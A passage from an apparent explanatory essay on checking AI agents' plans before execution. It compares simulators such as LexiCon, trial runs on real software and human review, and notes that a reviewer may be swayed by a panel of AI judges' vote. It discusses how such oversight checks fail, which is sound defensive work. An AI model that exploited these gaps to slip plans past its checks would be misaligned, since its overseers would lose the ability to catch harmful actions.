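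A simulator can reveal problems that no one wrote a rule for. *LexiCon* (2025) checks plans by carrying them out step by step in a formal model of the task and rejecting any that fail partway or miss the goal. A trial run on real software can catch more, because the software may behave in ways that the planner and judges don't account for. Trial runs work less well for actions whose effects depend on people, such as sending an email to every customer.

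A human reviewer can question the goal, which the other checks usually take for granted, but can also be swayed by the panel. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found no significant difference in how participants weighed the majority's opinion against the advisers' accuracy, whether the advisers were human or AI. A reviewer who first learns that all three AI judges approved a plan may therefore give an opinion that partly reflects the judges' opinion. The reviewer should read the plan and record a decision before seeing the vote.
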